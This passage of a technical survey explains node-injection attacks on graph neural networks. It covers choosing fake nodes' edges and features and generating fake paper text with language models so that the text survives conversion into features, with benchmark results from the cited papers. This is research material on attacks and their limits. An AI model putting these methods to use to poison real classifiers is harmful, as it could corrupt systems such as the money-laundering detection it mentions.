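The attack loss uses pseudo-labels from a surrogate GCN. It rewards errors after the fake nodes are deleted and penalises errors after ordinary nodes are deleted, so that other people's deletion requests do not trigger the damage early. Zhang and colleagues update edges and features together from the same gradient for 200 steps on the three citation networks.

In the main experiment, there are 5% as many fake nodes as real ones, and each fake node has five edges. The victim is a two-layer GCN trained on 90% of the real nodes, a much larger share than in most work on citation networks. The table gives the GCN's accuracy in percent before and after the owner deletes the fake nodes, for three unlearning methods. GIF and CEU estimate the influence of the deleted data on the weights, and gradient ascent directly raises the loss on the deleted data. Flickr is a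 larger network of images.

| Unlearning method | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | 81.6 → 61.0 | 73.8 → 20.7 | 83.5 → 24.4 | 43.2 → 28.6 |
| CEU | 79.0 → 58.0 | 72.7 → 22.8 | 81.0 → 21.5 | 43.2 → 28.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 82.6 → 47.9 | 73.5 → 41.4 | 82.8 → 68.0 | 43.2 → 30.1 |

The falls under GIF and CEU are large, even though the attacker planned for gradient ascent. Before deletion, the attack is well hidden on Citeseer and Pubmed but less so on Cora, where a GCN without fake nodes reached 85.0% in the GIF experiments, 3.4 points more than with them. The penalty for early damage also works. Without it, deleting ordinary nodes from Citeseer lowered the model's F1 score, a measure of classification quality, from 0.738 to 0.652, and with it the score stayed at 0.729. The penalty barely changed the damage from deleting the fake nodes.

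The unlearning method affects how much of the collapse comes from the careful design of the nodes. Under GIF, deleting randomly generated fake nodes from Cora did no harm, so the optimisation accounts for the 20.6-point fall there. Under gradient ascent, deleting random fake nodes from Cora caused a 31.3-point fall, compared with 34.7 points for the optimised ones. The optimisation started from a random injection in that case and added only 3.4 points. Gradient ascent seems so fragile on Cora that an attacker hardly needs a hypergradient to break it.

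## The adjacency step: choosing the fake nodes' edges

In the adjacency step, the attacker chooses which edges to give the fake nodes while keeping their features fixed. The hypergradient gives a slope for every possible edge, but the attacker can't add part of an edge. Attacks differ mainly in how they use the slopes to choose which edges to add.

### Why the largest slope can belong to the wrong edge

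Take the three linked papers P, Q and R again, and suppose that a link between P and a fake paper could have any weight $a$ from 0 to 1, which counts towards both papers' degrees. If the fake paper has a second feature of $f$ and already has $k$ links to papers elsewhere, P's second feature after one round of averaging is

$$\frac{a f}{\sqrt{(3+a)(1+k+a)}}.$$

The attacker can link P either to F, which has no links yet, or to G, a fake paper with a stronger feature and four links.

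| Fake paper | $f$ | $k$ | Slope at $a=0$ | Actual effect at $a=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 0 | 0.577 | 0.354 |
| G | 2 | 4 | 0.516 | 0.408 |

The slope overstates the effect of both links, because a full link also raises the degrees in the denominator. It overstates the effect more for F, which has no other links to dilute the change. An attacker who chooses by slope therefore links P to F, although linking P to G would do more damage.

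Besides ranking edges wrongly, choosing them by gradient may fail to improve the attacker's objective at all, as Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) show in *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*. Ordinary gradient ascent can use steps small enough for the slope to predict the result well. An edge change always has length one, so the prediction error can exceed the predicted gain. They illustrate this with a picture of two candidate edges, and the function $x-x^2+y^2$ behaves in the same way. At (0, 0) the slope is 1 for $x$ and 0 for $y$, so the attacker adds edge $x$, which leaves the objective at 0, although adding edge $y$ would have raised it to 1.

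An alternative is to try each candidate edge with the surrogate's weights fixed and keep the change that raises the objective most. With a linearised surrogate, changing an edge affects only its two end nodes and their neighbours, so the attacker can update the rows for those nodes instead of rerunning the model. For poisoning, the attacker retrains the surrogate after each accepted change.

They tested this on a graph of 1,045 Facebook users, where the attacker edited existing edges to widen the gap between men and women in how often the model made a positive prediction. When both methods started each step from the same graph and surrogate, exact scoring raised the objective in 28 steps and lowered it in one, while Metattack's choices raised it in five and lowered it in five.

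This comparison puts Metattack at a disadvantage because it measured each step with the surrogate's weights fixed, and most of Metattack's damage comes through retraining. Exact scoring also leaves out the effect of training, and including it would require the tens of thousands of training runs for each edge chosen that the hypergradient was meant to avoid. A poisoning attacker could instead use the hypergradient to shortlist perhaps 50 edges, then retrain the surrogate with each one.

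### Greedy addition

The simplest adjacency step adds one edge at a time, choosing each by its gradient, as Metattack does. AFGSM takes less computation. Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021) explain in *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* that it approximates the gradients with a closed-form formula and adds the edges with the largest values, up to the budget.

Adding many edges based on one set of gradients ignores how the edges interact. In an attack on the whole graph, several of the largest gradients may belong to edges around the same node, even though one edge would be enough to change its predicted class. Recomputing the gradients after adding each edge avoids this, but in a poisoning attack each recomputation requires another training run.

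Greedy addition also can't remove an edge that later proves useless. For a comparison with NIPA, Sun and colleagues adapted an older gradient attack to allow removals. The adapted attack first links the fake nodes at random, favouring partners with many edges. It then repeatedly adds the edge with the largest positive gradient and removes the one with the largest negative gradient, which keeps the total within the budget. It may make up to 20 times as many changes as there are edges in the budget.

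The random start keeps the classifier from filtering out the fake nodes, which have no edges at first. The need for it seems to come from the software rather than the mathematics, because the formula gave F a slope in the example above even though F had no edges.

### Fractional edges and projection

The attacker can adjust fractional weights for all the candidate edges together, as in Meta-PGD, instead of committing to edges one at a time. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) treats each weight as the probability that the attack changes that edge. The sum of the weights is then the expected number of changes, which the attacker keeps at or below the budget $\Delta$.

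A gradient step usually pushes the sum over the budget, so the attacker follows it with a projection, which replaces the weights with the nearest permitted ones:

$$w_j \leftarrow \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ w_j-\mu)\big).$$

The number $\mu$ is zero if clipping the weights to $[0, 1]$ already satisfies the budget. Otherwise the attacker chooses it so that the new weights add up to exactly $\Delta$. With weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and a budget of two edges, $\mu$ is 0.1 and the weights become 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. With a budget of one edge, $\mu$ is 0.4 and they become 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. If each fake node has its own edge budget, the attacker projects each node's weights separately.

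At the end, the attacker draws whole edges at random according to the weights. Foth and colleagues run 125 steps, draw 20 graphs and keep the most damaging one. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) also draws several graphs and keeps the best, in an evasion attack that redirects payments to hide money laundering.

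Drawing and testing several graphs matters because the best fractional graph may not resemble any real graph. Suppose the attacker may add one link to P and has ten copies of F. Linking all ten to P with a weight of 0.1 each stays within the budget and raises P's second feature to 0.477, whereas any single whole link raises it to only 0.354. Each copy of F has a degree of 0.1 in the fractional graph, so the GCN formula hardly reduces its influence. The optimisation will move towards this arrangement, but its apparent advantage disappears once the attacker draws whole edges.

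Fractional edges also require a model that can process them. A GCN can, because its formula works for any edge weights. Some graph transformers, in which every node attends to every other node, store a learned vector for each whole-number degree, so they have none for a degree of 2.3. Foth and colleagues combine 70% of the vector for degree 2 with 30% of the vector for degree 3. Their general rule is that the relaxed model's output must equal the original model's on every graph without fractional edges, and vary continuously between those graphs.

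One evasion attack turns node injection into an ordinary edge attack by first placing all the candidate fake nodes beside the graph, with no links to it. The attack then chooses edges, and any candidate left without one does not enter the graph. The candidates are real nodes from other graphs, so the attack has no feature step.

### Rounding only at the end

If the attacker rounds the edge weights to 0 or 1 after every step, small gains never accumulate. Zhang and colleagues, in their attack on unlearning, give the example of an edge whose weight starts at 0. A gradient step raises it to 0.2, rounding returns it to 0, and this repeats however many steps point in the same direction.

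They present this as a fault of standard projected gradient descent, but it applies only to versions that round within the loop. Heijmans and colleagues round after the last step, so a weight can remain at 0.2 after a projection and grow in later steps.

Zhang and colleagues avoid projection during the run by giving each possible edge an unrestricted variable $\bar a$ and computing its weight with the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-\bar a})$, which always lies between 0 and 1. Each gradient step updates $\bar a$, so changes accumulate across steps. After the last step, each fake node keeps only its $B$ heaviest edges, where $B$ is its edge budget.

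They prove that this rounding gives the closest permitted graph to the fractional one, measured by the sum of squared differences. For a row of weights $w_j$ and whole edges $a_j$, that sum is

$$\sum_j (w_j-a_j)^2=\sum_j w_j^2-2\sum_j w_ja_j+\sum_j a_j,$$

because $a_j^2=a_j$ when $a_j$ is 0 or 1. If every fake node uses its full budget, only the middle term depends on the choice of edges, and the heaviest edges make it largest. Without that assumption, the closest graph would leave out any edge with a weight below 0.5. And the closest graph need not be the most damaging one. The proof concerns distance between graphs, while the attacker cares about the victim's errors.

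Another weakness of the sigmoid method is that the attacker applies the budget only at the end. If every variable starts near 0, every weight starts near 0.5, and each fake node on Cora has the equivalent of 1,354 edges instead of the five allowed. The attacker then optimises on a graph very unlike the final one. Starting with a realistic total brings back the problem of small updates. Spreading five edges evenly over 2,708 candidates gives each a weight of 0.0018, where the sigmoid is about 135 times flatter than at 0.5, so the variables barely change. In practice, Zhang and colleagues start from the edges of a simpler attack, so a few candidates begin with higher weights than the rest.

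### Gumbel top-k sampling

Another way to avoid a fractional graph that no real graph resembles is to pick nearly whole edges throughout the optimisation. Tao and colleagues give each candidate edge a score $z_i$, add random noise, and compute

$$w_i=\frac{\exp\big((z_i+\epsilon g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((z_j+\epsilon g_j)/\tau\big)},\qquad g_i=-\ln(-\ln u_i),$$

where each $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The noise $g_i$ follows the Gumbel distribution, which has a convenient property. With $\epsilon=1$, the candidate with the highest noisy score is a random draw in which each candidate's chance is proportional to $e^{z_i}$. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the chances are 67%, 24% and 9%.

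The temperature $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights are. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one candidate, so the surrogate's input is close to a real edge, but gradients can still flow back to the scores. The factor $\epsilon$ controls exploration, starting high so that the attacker tries edges with mediocre scores, and shrinking over time. To pick $k$ edges, the attacker repeats the draw $k$ times, excluding the candidates already picked, and adds up the results. The weights are still not exactly 0 or 1, so the attacker has to round them at the end, but rounding changes them much less than in the sigmoid method.

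Tao and colleagues use this for an evasion attack with a single fake node. In one version, they optimise the scores separately for each target. In another, they train a neural network to produce the scores from the fake node's features and information about the target and the candidates. Once trained, the network is about 500 times faster because it needs no new optimisation for each target.

*Everything Perturbed All at Once* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses Gumbel top-k for poisoning, although its attack edits existing edges. The attack stores a score for every pair of nodes. In each iteration, it draws a sparse graph with $k$ edges per node, trains the surrogate on it for one step, and updates the scores with an approximate hypergradient. At the end, it compares the learned edge probabilities with the original graph and draws as many changes as the budget allows, favouring the largest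 differences.

Only this last draw uses the budget, so one run can produce poisoned graphs for any budget, whereas greedy addition needs another cycle for each extra edge. Liu and colleagues report almost the same damage as earlier hypergradient attacks, with less than a sixth of the computing time and about an eleventh of the graphics memory.

Setting $k$ to the number of nodes eliminates sampling error, and the method converges as fast as ordinary gradient descent. But the surrogate then has to average over a graph in which every node is linked to every other, and repeated averaging over such a graph makes all nodes have similar representations. A small $k$ avoids this and takes less computation, but makes the gradient noisier. The noise is mild if the learned probabilities concentrate on a few edges per node.

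### Scoring the targets instead of the edges

TDGIA, the attack by Zou and colleagues, chooses edges with a heuristic that estimates how vulnerable each existing node is. The attacker needs one score per node, not one gradient per pair. Chen and colleagues built a variant called ATDGIA, which scores a node $u$ as

$$s_u=(1-p_u)\;\mathbb{1}[\hat y_u=y'_u]\;\left(\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{b\,d_u}}+\frac{0.1}{d_u}\right).$$

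Here $p_u$ is the surrogate's probability for the class $y'_u$ that the attacker takes to be correct. The factor $1-p_u$ favours nodes that the model classifies with low confidence, since a small perturbation can change their predicted class. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 while the model's prediction $\hat y_u$ is still $y'_u$ and 0 once it changes, so the attacker stops adding edges to that node. Chen and colleagues include the indicator to avoid damaging homophily more than necessary.

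The bracket measures how much one fake neighbour can influence the node. In a GCN, a fake node that uses its full budget of $b$ edges has a weight of roughly $1/\sqrt{b\,d_u}$ in the average for a node with degree $d_u$. In a model that takes a plain average of the neighbours, the weight is $1/d_u$. The score combines the two weights, presumably because the attacker does not know which kind of model the victim is. With $b=20$, the bracket is 0.301 for a paper with one link, 0.126 for a paper with four and 0.057 for a paper with sixteen. Papers with few links are the easiest to influence because they have few real neighbours to offset the fake one.

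The score doesn't depend on the fake node's features, so it is fast to compute but doesn't account for whether a particular fake node suits a particular target. It also measures only the direct effect of an edge. For poisoning, a labelled paper with many citations may be a better node to connect to than an unlabelled one with few, because it lets the attacker influence the weights, but the score would rank it low. Chen and colleagues designed ATDGIA for evasion, where the weights are already fixed, so this doesn't matter.

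### NIPA's trial and error

Sun and colleagues' NIPA uses a reinforcement-learning agent instead of edge gradients. The agent builds the poisoned graph one edge at a time and learns from the results which choices work. At each step it picks a fake node, connects it to another node in the graph, real or fake, and then sets the fake node's label. It stops when the edge budget is used up.

Choosing all three things at once would be impractical, because 27 fake nodes on Cora and seven classes give 516,915 combinations. The agent instead chooses them in sequence using three separate neural networks, each of which takes the earlier choices into account where they matter, so it compares only 27 + 2,735 + 7 = 2,769 options per step. The networks estimate the long-run value of each option, an approach known as Q-learning.

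After each step, the attacker trains a simulated classifier on the current graph and checks its accuracy on a validation set. The reward is +1 if accuracy fell and −1 otherwise. This reward captures the effect on training without second derivatives, and it is measured after adding a whole edge, which avoids the problems with slopes. Because the agent also values future rewards, it can learn to add an edge that does nothing now but makes a later edge more damaging. NIPA multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each step into the future, so a reward 20 edges later counts for 12% of its value.

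The method requires a new training run for every edge the agent tries, over many practice attacks. The reward is also crude. An edge that lowers accuracy by five points earns the same +1 as one that lowers it by a tenth of a point, and an edge with no effect earns the same −1 as one that raises it. Sun and colleagues chose this form because accuracy barely changes from one edge to the next, and using accuracy directly as the reward made learning unstable.

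NIPA has no feature step. It gives each fake node the average features of the real nodes plus random noise. Tao and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning works poorly with the huge number of possible feature combinations, which may be why NIPA does not optimise features.

### From 73,000 candidates to 287 million

With fake nodes equal to 1% of the graph, the attacker has 73,116 possible edges to real papers on Cora, or about 60,000 on Cora's largest connected component of 2,485 papers, which many experiments use. On ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 computer science papers, 1% is 1,693 fake nodes, which gives about 287 million possible edges. This graph is 63 times larger than Cora but has about 3,900 times as many possible edges, because the number of fake nodes and the number of real papers they can connect to both grow with the graph.

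Storing 287 million weights takes little more than a gigabyte, but the computation is harder because the surrogate has to pass features along every fractional edge. Ogbn-arxiv has about 1.17 million real edges, so the candidates multiply the work of averaging by nearly 250. An attacker who unrolls 100 training steps repeats that work 100 times in the forward pass and 100 times in the backward pass.

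As a remedy, Geisler and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the attacker optimise only a random block of candidates at a time and set all other weights to zero. Both Foth and colleagues and Heijmans and colleagues adopt this approach. In the version by Heijmans and colleagues, once at least half the weights in the block are above zero, the attacker replaces the half with the smallest weights with new random candidates. After a set number of iterations, the attacker stops replacing candidates and finishes optimising the last block. The block must hold at least as many candidates as the budget has edges, or the attacker could not use the whole budget.

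Memory use then depends on the size of the block instead of the graph, but the attacker may never consider the best edges. With a block of a million candidates on ogbn-arxiv, seeing every candidate once would take over 570 refreshes, even if none came up twice. An edge that is valuable only in combination with another can also drop out of the block before the other is sampled.

**Neighbourhoods of the targets.** A two-layer GNN carries features over two links, so a fake node can affect a target only by linking to it or to one of its neighbours. Tao and colleagues therefore consider only these nodes as partners. If the target is a paper with four citation links, each fake node has five possible partners instead of thousands. They suggest that this narrow choice may be why the attack only equalled AFGSM on Citeseer against APPNP, a GNN that averages over more than two rounds.

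The saving shrinks when the attacker targets many nodes at once, because their neighbourhoods together cover much of the graph. Zhang and colleagues use the same restriction on Flickr but also have to sample, taking candidates only from the neighbours of a tenth of the test nodes. They also drop all edges between fake nodes, assuming these contribute little.

For poisoning, restricting the search to the targets' neighbourhoods could exclude the most useful edges, which may be near labelled nodes far from any target. A better candidate set would also include the labelled nodes and their neighbours. On Cora, with 140 labelled nodes and an average of four links per node, this adds at most about 700 nodes, or a quarter of the graph.

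Chen and colleagues handle large graphs, including ogbn-arxiv, with SeqGIA. The attacker ranks the targets by their ATDGIA score, attacks a batch of the most vulnerable ones with a gradient method, then moves to the next batch. Each search is small, but it considers only the targets in its own batch. The attacker can therefore pass over an edge that would do moderate damage to many targets in different batches, in favour of one that changes the prediction for a single target in the current batch. A poisoning attacker who used SeqGIA would also be choosing batches by how easily a fake neighbour could change each target's prediction directly, because the ATDGIA score doesn't account for how easily retraining could change it.

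## The feature step: choosing the fake nodes' features

In the feature step, the attacker keeps the edges fixed and changes the fake nodes' features. If a feature can take any value in a range, the attacker can follow the gradient directly, without the rounding that complicates the choice of edges. The edges still strongly affect this step because the gradient depends on them.

### How the edges shape the gradient

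In the linearised GNN, the score of a real node $v$ for class $c$ is

$$Z_{vc}=\sum_u s_{vu}\,x_u^\top w_c,\qquad s_{vu}=(\hat{A}'^2)_{vu},$$

where $\hat{A}'$ is the normalised adjacency matrix of the poisoned graph, $x_u$ holds the features of node $u$, and $w_c$ is the column of $W$ for class $c$. A fake node $f$ contributes one term to this sum, so the slope of the score with respect to its features is $s_{vf}w_c$. Suppose the attacker wants to minimise the total margin of a set $T$ of target nodes. If $c_v$ is the class of target $v$ and $c'_v$ is the rival class with the highest score, the gradient with the weights fixed is

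$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}}{\partial x_f}=\sum_{v\in T}s_{vf}\,(w_{c_v}-w_{c'_v}),\qquad s_{vf}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v\tilde d_f}}\sum_{v\to u\to f}\frac{1}{\tilde d_u}.$$

Here $\tilde d$ is a node's degree plus one. The second sum covers every two-step path from $v$ to $f$, and a step may go from a node to itself.

In the toy graph, where F has a single link to P, two such paths connect P and F: one pauses at P and the other at F. Their weight is therefore $s_{PF}=(1/4+1/2)/\sqrt{4\times2}=0.265$. Q and R reach F only through P, so each has weight 0.102. If F also links to Q and R, all three weights become 0.25. The effect on P falls slightly, but the total effect of raising F's second feature by one grows from 0.47 to 0.75.

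If a fake node has no edges, no path connects it to any target, so every weight in the sum is zero and so is the gradient. In a poisoning attack, the features of an unlabelled fake node enter the training loss only through labelled nodes within two links, so without edges they have no effect on training either. An attacker therefore has to give a fake node at least one edge before a feature step can be useful. The exception is a labelled fake node in the training set, whose features affect the model's weights even if it has no neighbours.

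With a single target, the edges change the length of the gradient but not its direction, so the same features are best wherever the fake node sits. With several targets, the edges also change its direction. In a two-class problem, features that push a class 1 paper towards class 2 make a class 2 paper harder to misclassify. If a fake node reaches one target of each class with equal weight, their contributions to the gradient cancel and no change to its features helps, so the attacker has to change the edges instead.

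### Projected gradient steps

The usual method for continuous features is projected gradient descent (PGD), or ascent if the attacker writes the goal as a loss to maximise. After each gradient step, the attacker clips every feature to the permitted range:

$$x_f\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(x_f-\eta\,\nabla_{x_f}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}},\;x_{\min},\,x_{\max}\big).$$

Chen and colleagues set $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ to the smallest and largest entries anywhere in the original feature matrix. Zou and colleagues use a narrower range. On ogbn-arxiv, where each paper has 128 features with values between −1.39 and 1.64, they allow values from −1 to 1.

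Restricting each feature to a range limits the attack only weakly. With a linearised surrogate, fixed weights, one target and one rival class, the gradient is the same at every step, so each feature with a nonzero gradient moves until it hits a bound. The fake paper ends up with nearly all of its 128 features at −1 or 1. Each value is plausible by itself, but the combination may not resemble any real paper. Chen and colleagues prove, for a simplified attack, that PGD never increases the cosine similarity between a fake node and its target.

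Repeated steps are more useful against a full GCN because its ReLU layer makes the gradient depend on the current features. They also help in poisoning, where the surrogate's weights change whenever the attacker retrains it.

### TDGIA's smooth objective

The choice of loss decides which targets pull hardest on the features. If $p_v$ is the probability that the surrogate gives to target $v$'s assumed class, an attacker who reverses the training loss minimises $\ln p_v$. Zou and colleagues object that its slope, $1/p_v$, goes to infinity as $p_v$ approaches zero. TDGIA instead minimises the average over the targets of

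$$\max(r+\ln p_v,\,0)^2,$$

where $r$ is a constant. Once $p_v$ falls below $e^{-r}$, the target no longer affects the gradient.

The infinite slope is less of a problem than it looks, because features affect $p_v$ through the softmax, and the slope of $\ln p_v$ with respect to the assumed class's score is only $1-p_v$. Software can still have numerical trouble if it computes a tiny probability before taking its logarithm. But the larger benefit of TDGIA's loss is probably that, like the tanh margin, it keeps the optimiser from working further on targets that are already misclassified. The table compares the slopes with respect to the score, using $r=4$ as an example.

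| $p_v$ | Slope of $\ln p_v$ | Slope of TDGIA's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 3.31 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 |

TDGIA's loss gives the most weight to undecided targets, although one at 0.05 still counts for more than one at 0.9.

In TDGIA, Zou and colleagues also replace clipping with a sine function that maps any number into the allowed range. If the attacker clips inside the function being differentiated, a feature that leaves the range gets zero gradient and stays at the bound. The sine function is flat only at isolated points, so a feature can usually move away from the bound again. Standard PGD also avoids the problem, because it clips after the gradient step.

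In tests on the KDD competition's citation network, the smooth objective improved TDGIA and two simpler attacks. TDGIA's advantage came partly from this objective and partly from its choice of edges, which almost doubled the damage.

### Margin and direction losses

Maximising cross-entropy in the feature step lowers the true class's score and raises the score of every rival, whereas a margin loss raises only the strongest rival's. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.4 and its rivals have 0.35 and 0.25. The gradient of cross-entropy is −0.6 with respect to the true class's score, and 0.35 and 0.25 with respect to the rivals' scores. Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Stronger and Transferable Node Injection Attacks*, therefore overstate the fault when they argue that cross-entropy is the wrong loss because it lowers the true class's score regardless of which rival could overtake it.

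Their attack, MDTA, combines the margin loss with three other changes. One is a direction loss, used for roughly the first two thirds of the run, that rewards the attacker for moving away from the random starting point, measured by the cosine similarity of the model's outputs. This is meant to keep the attack from settling on whichever rival class is easiest to approach at the start. Another is to perturb the surrogate's weights before the attack, so that the fake nodes depend less on that surrogate.

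Jain and Dutta's remaining change is to divide the gradient by its length, so features with steeper gradients move further. Many PGD attacks instead use only the sign of the gradient, which moves every feature by the same amount. For a gradient of (0.9, 0.1), a sign step moves both features equally, while a normalised step moves them by 0.99 and 0.11. In the abstract, they attribute the gain to the $L_\infty$ norm, which corresponds to the sign step, but the paper's argument and results support the normalised step.

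The evasion tests used up to 200 fake nodes and 500 edges. The table gives a GCN's percentage accuracy when the surrogate was a separately trained GCN.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, sign steps | 33.2 | 21.4 |
| PGD, normalised steps | 26.1 | 18.0 |
| Margin loss, sign steps | 32.7 | 20.2 |
| Margin and direction losses, sign steps | 21.0 | 19.4 |
| MDTA, sign steps | 20.4 | 18.5 |
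| MDTA, normalised steps | 18.3 | 16.0 |

MDTA with normalised steps beats ordinary PGD by 15 points on Cora and 5 on Citeseer. Changing only the step in PGD achieves about half of this gain on Cora and more than half on Citeseer. The margin loss adds little by itself. The direction loss adds nearly 12 points on Cora but less than one on Citeseer. Without the margin loss, it made the attack much weaker than PGD, leaving accuracy on Cora at 52.1%. An attacker with a new graph would have to test which of these changes helps.

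### Words under a count limit

The original Cora and Citeseer features are binary, so the attacker can't give a word more weight in a fake paper than it has in a real one and can only choose which words to include. If the model is linear and the budget allows $m$ words, the best choice is the $m$ words for which the attack loss has the most negative slopes.

AFGSM, the attack by Wang, Luo and colleagues, comes close to this rule. For a target of class $c$ and a rival class $c'$, it marks all the words that lower the margin, which are those with a larger weight for $c'$ than for $c$. It then picks marked words at random, within its limits on the number of words and on unusual word pairs.

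Choosing words at random makes the attack somewhat weaker. If three marked words have slopes of −0.9, −0.5 and −0.1 and the limit is two, the best pair lowers the loss by 1.4, while a random pair lowers it by 1.0 on average. But random choice also gives the fake papers different contents, which may make them harder to spot.

AFGSM is fast because it never recomputes the marked words. It doesn't need to, because it has only one target and so the edges cannot change the sign of any slope. To keep the formulas simple, it also assumes that a new edge leaves the real nodes' degrees unchanged. In the toy graph, this assumption would raise F's weight in P's score from 0.265 to 0.340, a 28% error that does not change the signs.

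Wang, Luo and colleagues tested AFGSM by adding 10 fake nodes and 20 edges around each target and retraining the victim. On Cora, a GCN classified 92.8% of the targets correctly without an attack, 86.8% with randomly generated fake nodes, and 30.4% with AFGSM. AFGSM holds the surrogate's weights fixed, a shortcut that barely worked for Metattack. It works here because the fake nodes can be neighbours of the target and influence its prediction directly. Retraining the surrogate after adding each fake node reduced the GCN's accuracy on the targets further, to 21.2%.

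In another test, they replaced the designed features with those of random real nodes and optimised only the edges, which made the attack much weaker. By contrast, Zügner and Günnemann found that letting Metattack change features as well as edges did not improve the attack on Citeseer. Wang, Luo and colleagues explain that a modification attacker can alter an existing node's features only slightly, whereas an injection attacker chooses a fake node's entire feature vector.

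For nonlinear models, the attacker can add words in small batches and recompute the gradient after each batch. In *Intruding with Words*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) start with fake nodes that have no words and repeatedly switch on the words with the strongest gradients until every node has used its word budget. They leave out the rule on word pairs because almost every pair occurs together somewhere in their data, so the rule excludes very little.

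In *Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning*, Tao and colleagues select words with the same Gumbel top-k sampling they use for edges. A neural network scores every word for every fake node, and a differentiable selector keeps the highest-scoring node-word pairs within a budget shared by all the fake nodes. The attacker retrains the surrogate at every iteration, so the scores can adapt to its changing weights.

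A tighter word limit weakens the attack. With one fake node and one edge on Citeseer, Tao and colleagues' optimisation caused the model to misclassify 95.0% of targets when the fake paper could have as many words as the longest real one, and 87.0% when it could have only the average number. Copying the features of a random real paper from the most likely wrong class raised the rate from 22.0% on the clean graph to 27.8%. With so few edges, nearly all the damage came from feature vectors that no real paper has.

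Tao and colleagues also found that ignoring the binary format can make an attack look stronger than it is. When they rounded NIPA's noisy features to 0 or 1, the attack on Citeseer did no better than random injection. When they left the features unrounded and used the original poisoning setting, they reproduced the published damage, which they attribute to the continuous values.

### Features copied from class statistics

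An attacker can also choose features without using gradients, by making each fake node resemble a typical member of some class. In GANI, Fang and colleagues pick a random class for each fake node and find the features that are most often nonzero in that class. They give the fake node as many of these features as the average real node has, and set each one to the mean of the nonzero values in that class. For binary features this mean is always 1, so the same procedure works for binary and continuous features.

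NIPA adds noise to every entry of a fake node's feature vector. Real feature vectors are mostly zeros, so the fake node looks unlike any real one. GANI avoids this problem by averaging only the nonzero values. However, it gives the same features to every fake node of the same class. If an attacker adds 27 fake papers to Cora, which has seven classes, at least four of them must have identical features. Fang and colleagues suggest adding some randomness.

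GANI's features do not depend on the edges, so the attack relies on its edge search to place a fake paper typical of one class among papers of another. This suits poisoning better than evasion with one fake node, because Tao and colleagues' test of copied features suggests that a single ordinary neighbour rarely changes a prediction when the model's weights are fixed.

### Turning optimised features into text

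Most attacks assume that the attacker can set the feature matrix directly. In practice, someone who submits a fake paper controls its text, and the model's owner converts that text into features. Wang, Luo and colleagues changed only edges when they attacked the Reddit dataset, because its features had already been preprocessed in a way an attacker could not control.

Lei and colleagues compared three methods to test whether optimised features can survive the conversion. They ran evasion attacks on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, in most tests against a three-layer GCN.

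**Inverting the features.** ITGIA first optimises a fake node's embedding, the list of numbers that the language model GTR would produce from the node's text. GTR's embeddings always have length 1, so the attack rescales the embedding to that length after every update. A second model then generates text from the embedding, but the text usually does not match it, because very few points on the unit sphere correspond to sensible text. On Cora, the recovered text's embedding had an average cosine similarity of only 0.14 to the optimised one. Adding a term that keeps fake nodes similar to their neighbours raised this to 0.67, but the text remained incoherent.

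VTGIA uses GPT-3.5 to write harmful text directly. One prompt is for text unlike the neighbouring papers, another is for text on an unrelated subject such as sport or art, and a third is for a paper that could belong to many classes at once. The resulting texts are readable but do little harm.

WTGIA first selects binary word features with the batch method described above, then has a language model write a text that contains the chosen words and avoids the rest of a 500-word vocabulary. With an open model, the attacker can block the unchosen words during generation. If the text is missing some chosen words, the attacker asks the model for corrections and keeps the version that includes the most.

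On Cora with GTR embeddings, the GCN's accuracy was 87.2% without an attack and 31.1% under the strongest attack that set the embeddings directly. The best prompted texts lowered it only to 80.8%. Inverted texts lowered it to 65.8% when combined with the similarity term and one of Chen and colleagues' methods for choosing edges. WTGIA lowered the accuracy of a GCN that used word features from 86.5% to about 48%, close to the result of injecting the same word features directly, without generating text.

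A larger word budget makes the attack stronger in theory, but the language model then leaves out more of the chosen words. On Cora and Citeseer, WTGIA was strongest with a budget of about 10% of the vocabulary, or 50 words, and weaker with larger ones. On PubMed, GPT-3.5 could no longer write meaningful text on a set topic once the budget reached 15%. Requiring the text to stay on topic also weakened the attack.

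A theorem in the paper shows why an attacker who also wants to avoid detection needs so many words. Suppose the target contains $k$ vocabulary words, the fake node may contain $m$, and their cosine similarity must exceed $c$. The fake node can then have at most about $m-c\sqrt{mk}$ words that the target lacks, and these are the words that do the harm. With $k=20$ and $c=0.5$, a budget of 20 words allows 10 harmful ones, and a budget of 40 allows 25. Doubling the budget more than doubles the number of harmful words but makes it much harder to write a natural text.

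The attacker also has to guess how the owner will convert the text into features. When the victim used GTR instead of word features, WTGIA's texts lowered accuracy on Cora only to about 78%. The inverted texts had almost no effect on a victim that used word features, because most of their odd vocabulary was not on the victim's word list. An owner can also classify the papers with a language model that ignores the graph, so injected neighbours cannot affect the result. On PubMed this was 89.8% accurate in a sample of 1,000 papers, slightly better than the GCN on clean data. On Cora it was only 67.9% accurate, so the owner would give up a lot of accuracy for that protection.

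Later attacks choose the fake nodes' text instead of setting their features directly. *Navigating the Black Box* uses a language model to write several candidate texts for each fake node and keeps the one least similar to the target and its most influential neighbours, without using a feature gradient. Its prompts keep the text within the dataset's subject because defences can filter out nodes that are too dissimilar. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) uses an evolutionary search over edges and text together. *S-GAP* (2026), which attacks language models that take graphs as input, defines injection as adding nodes, edges and texts, so the attacker has no feature matrix to edit.

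## Alternating the two steps, and why it can beat a joint update

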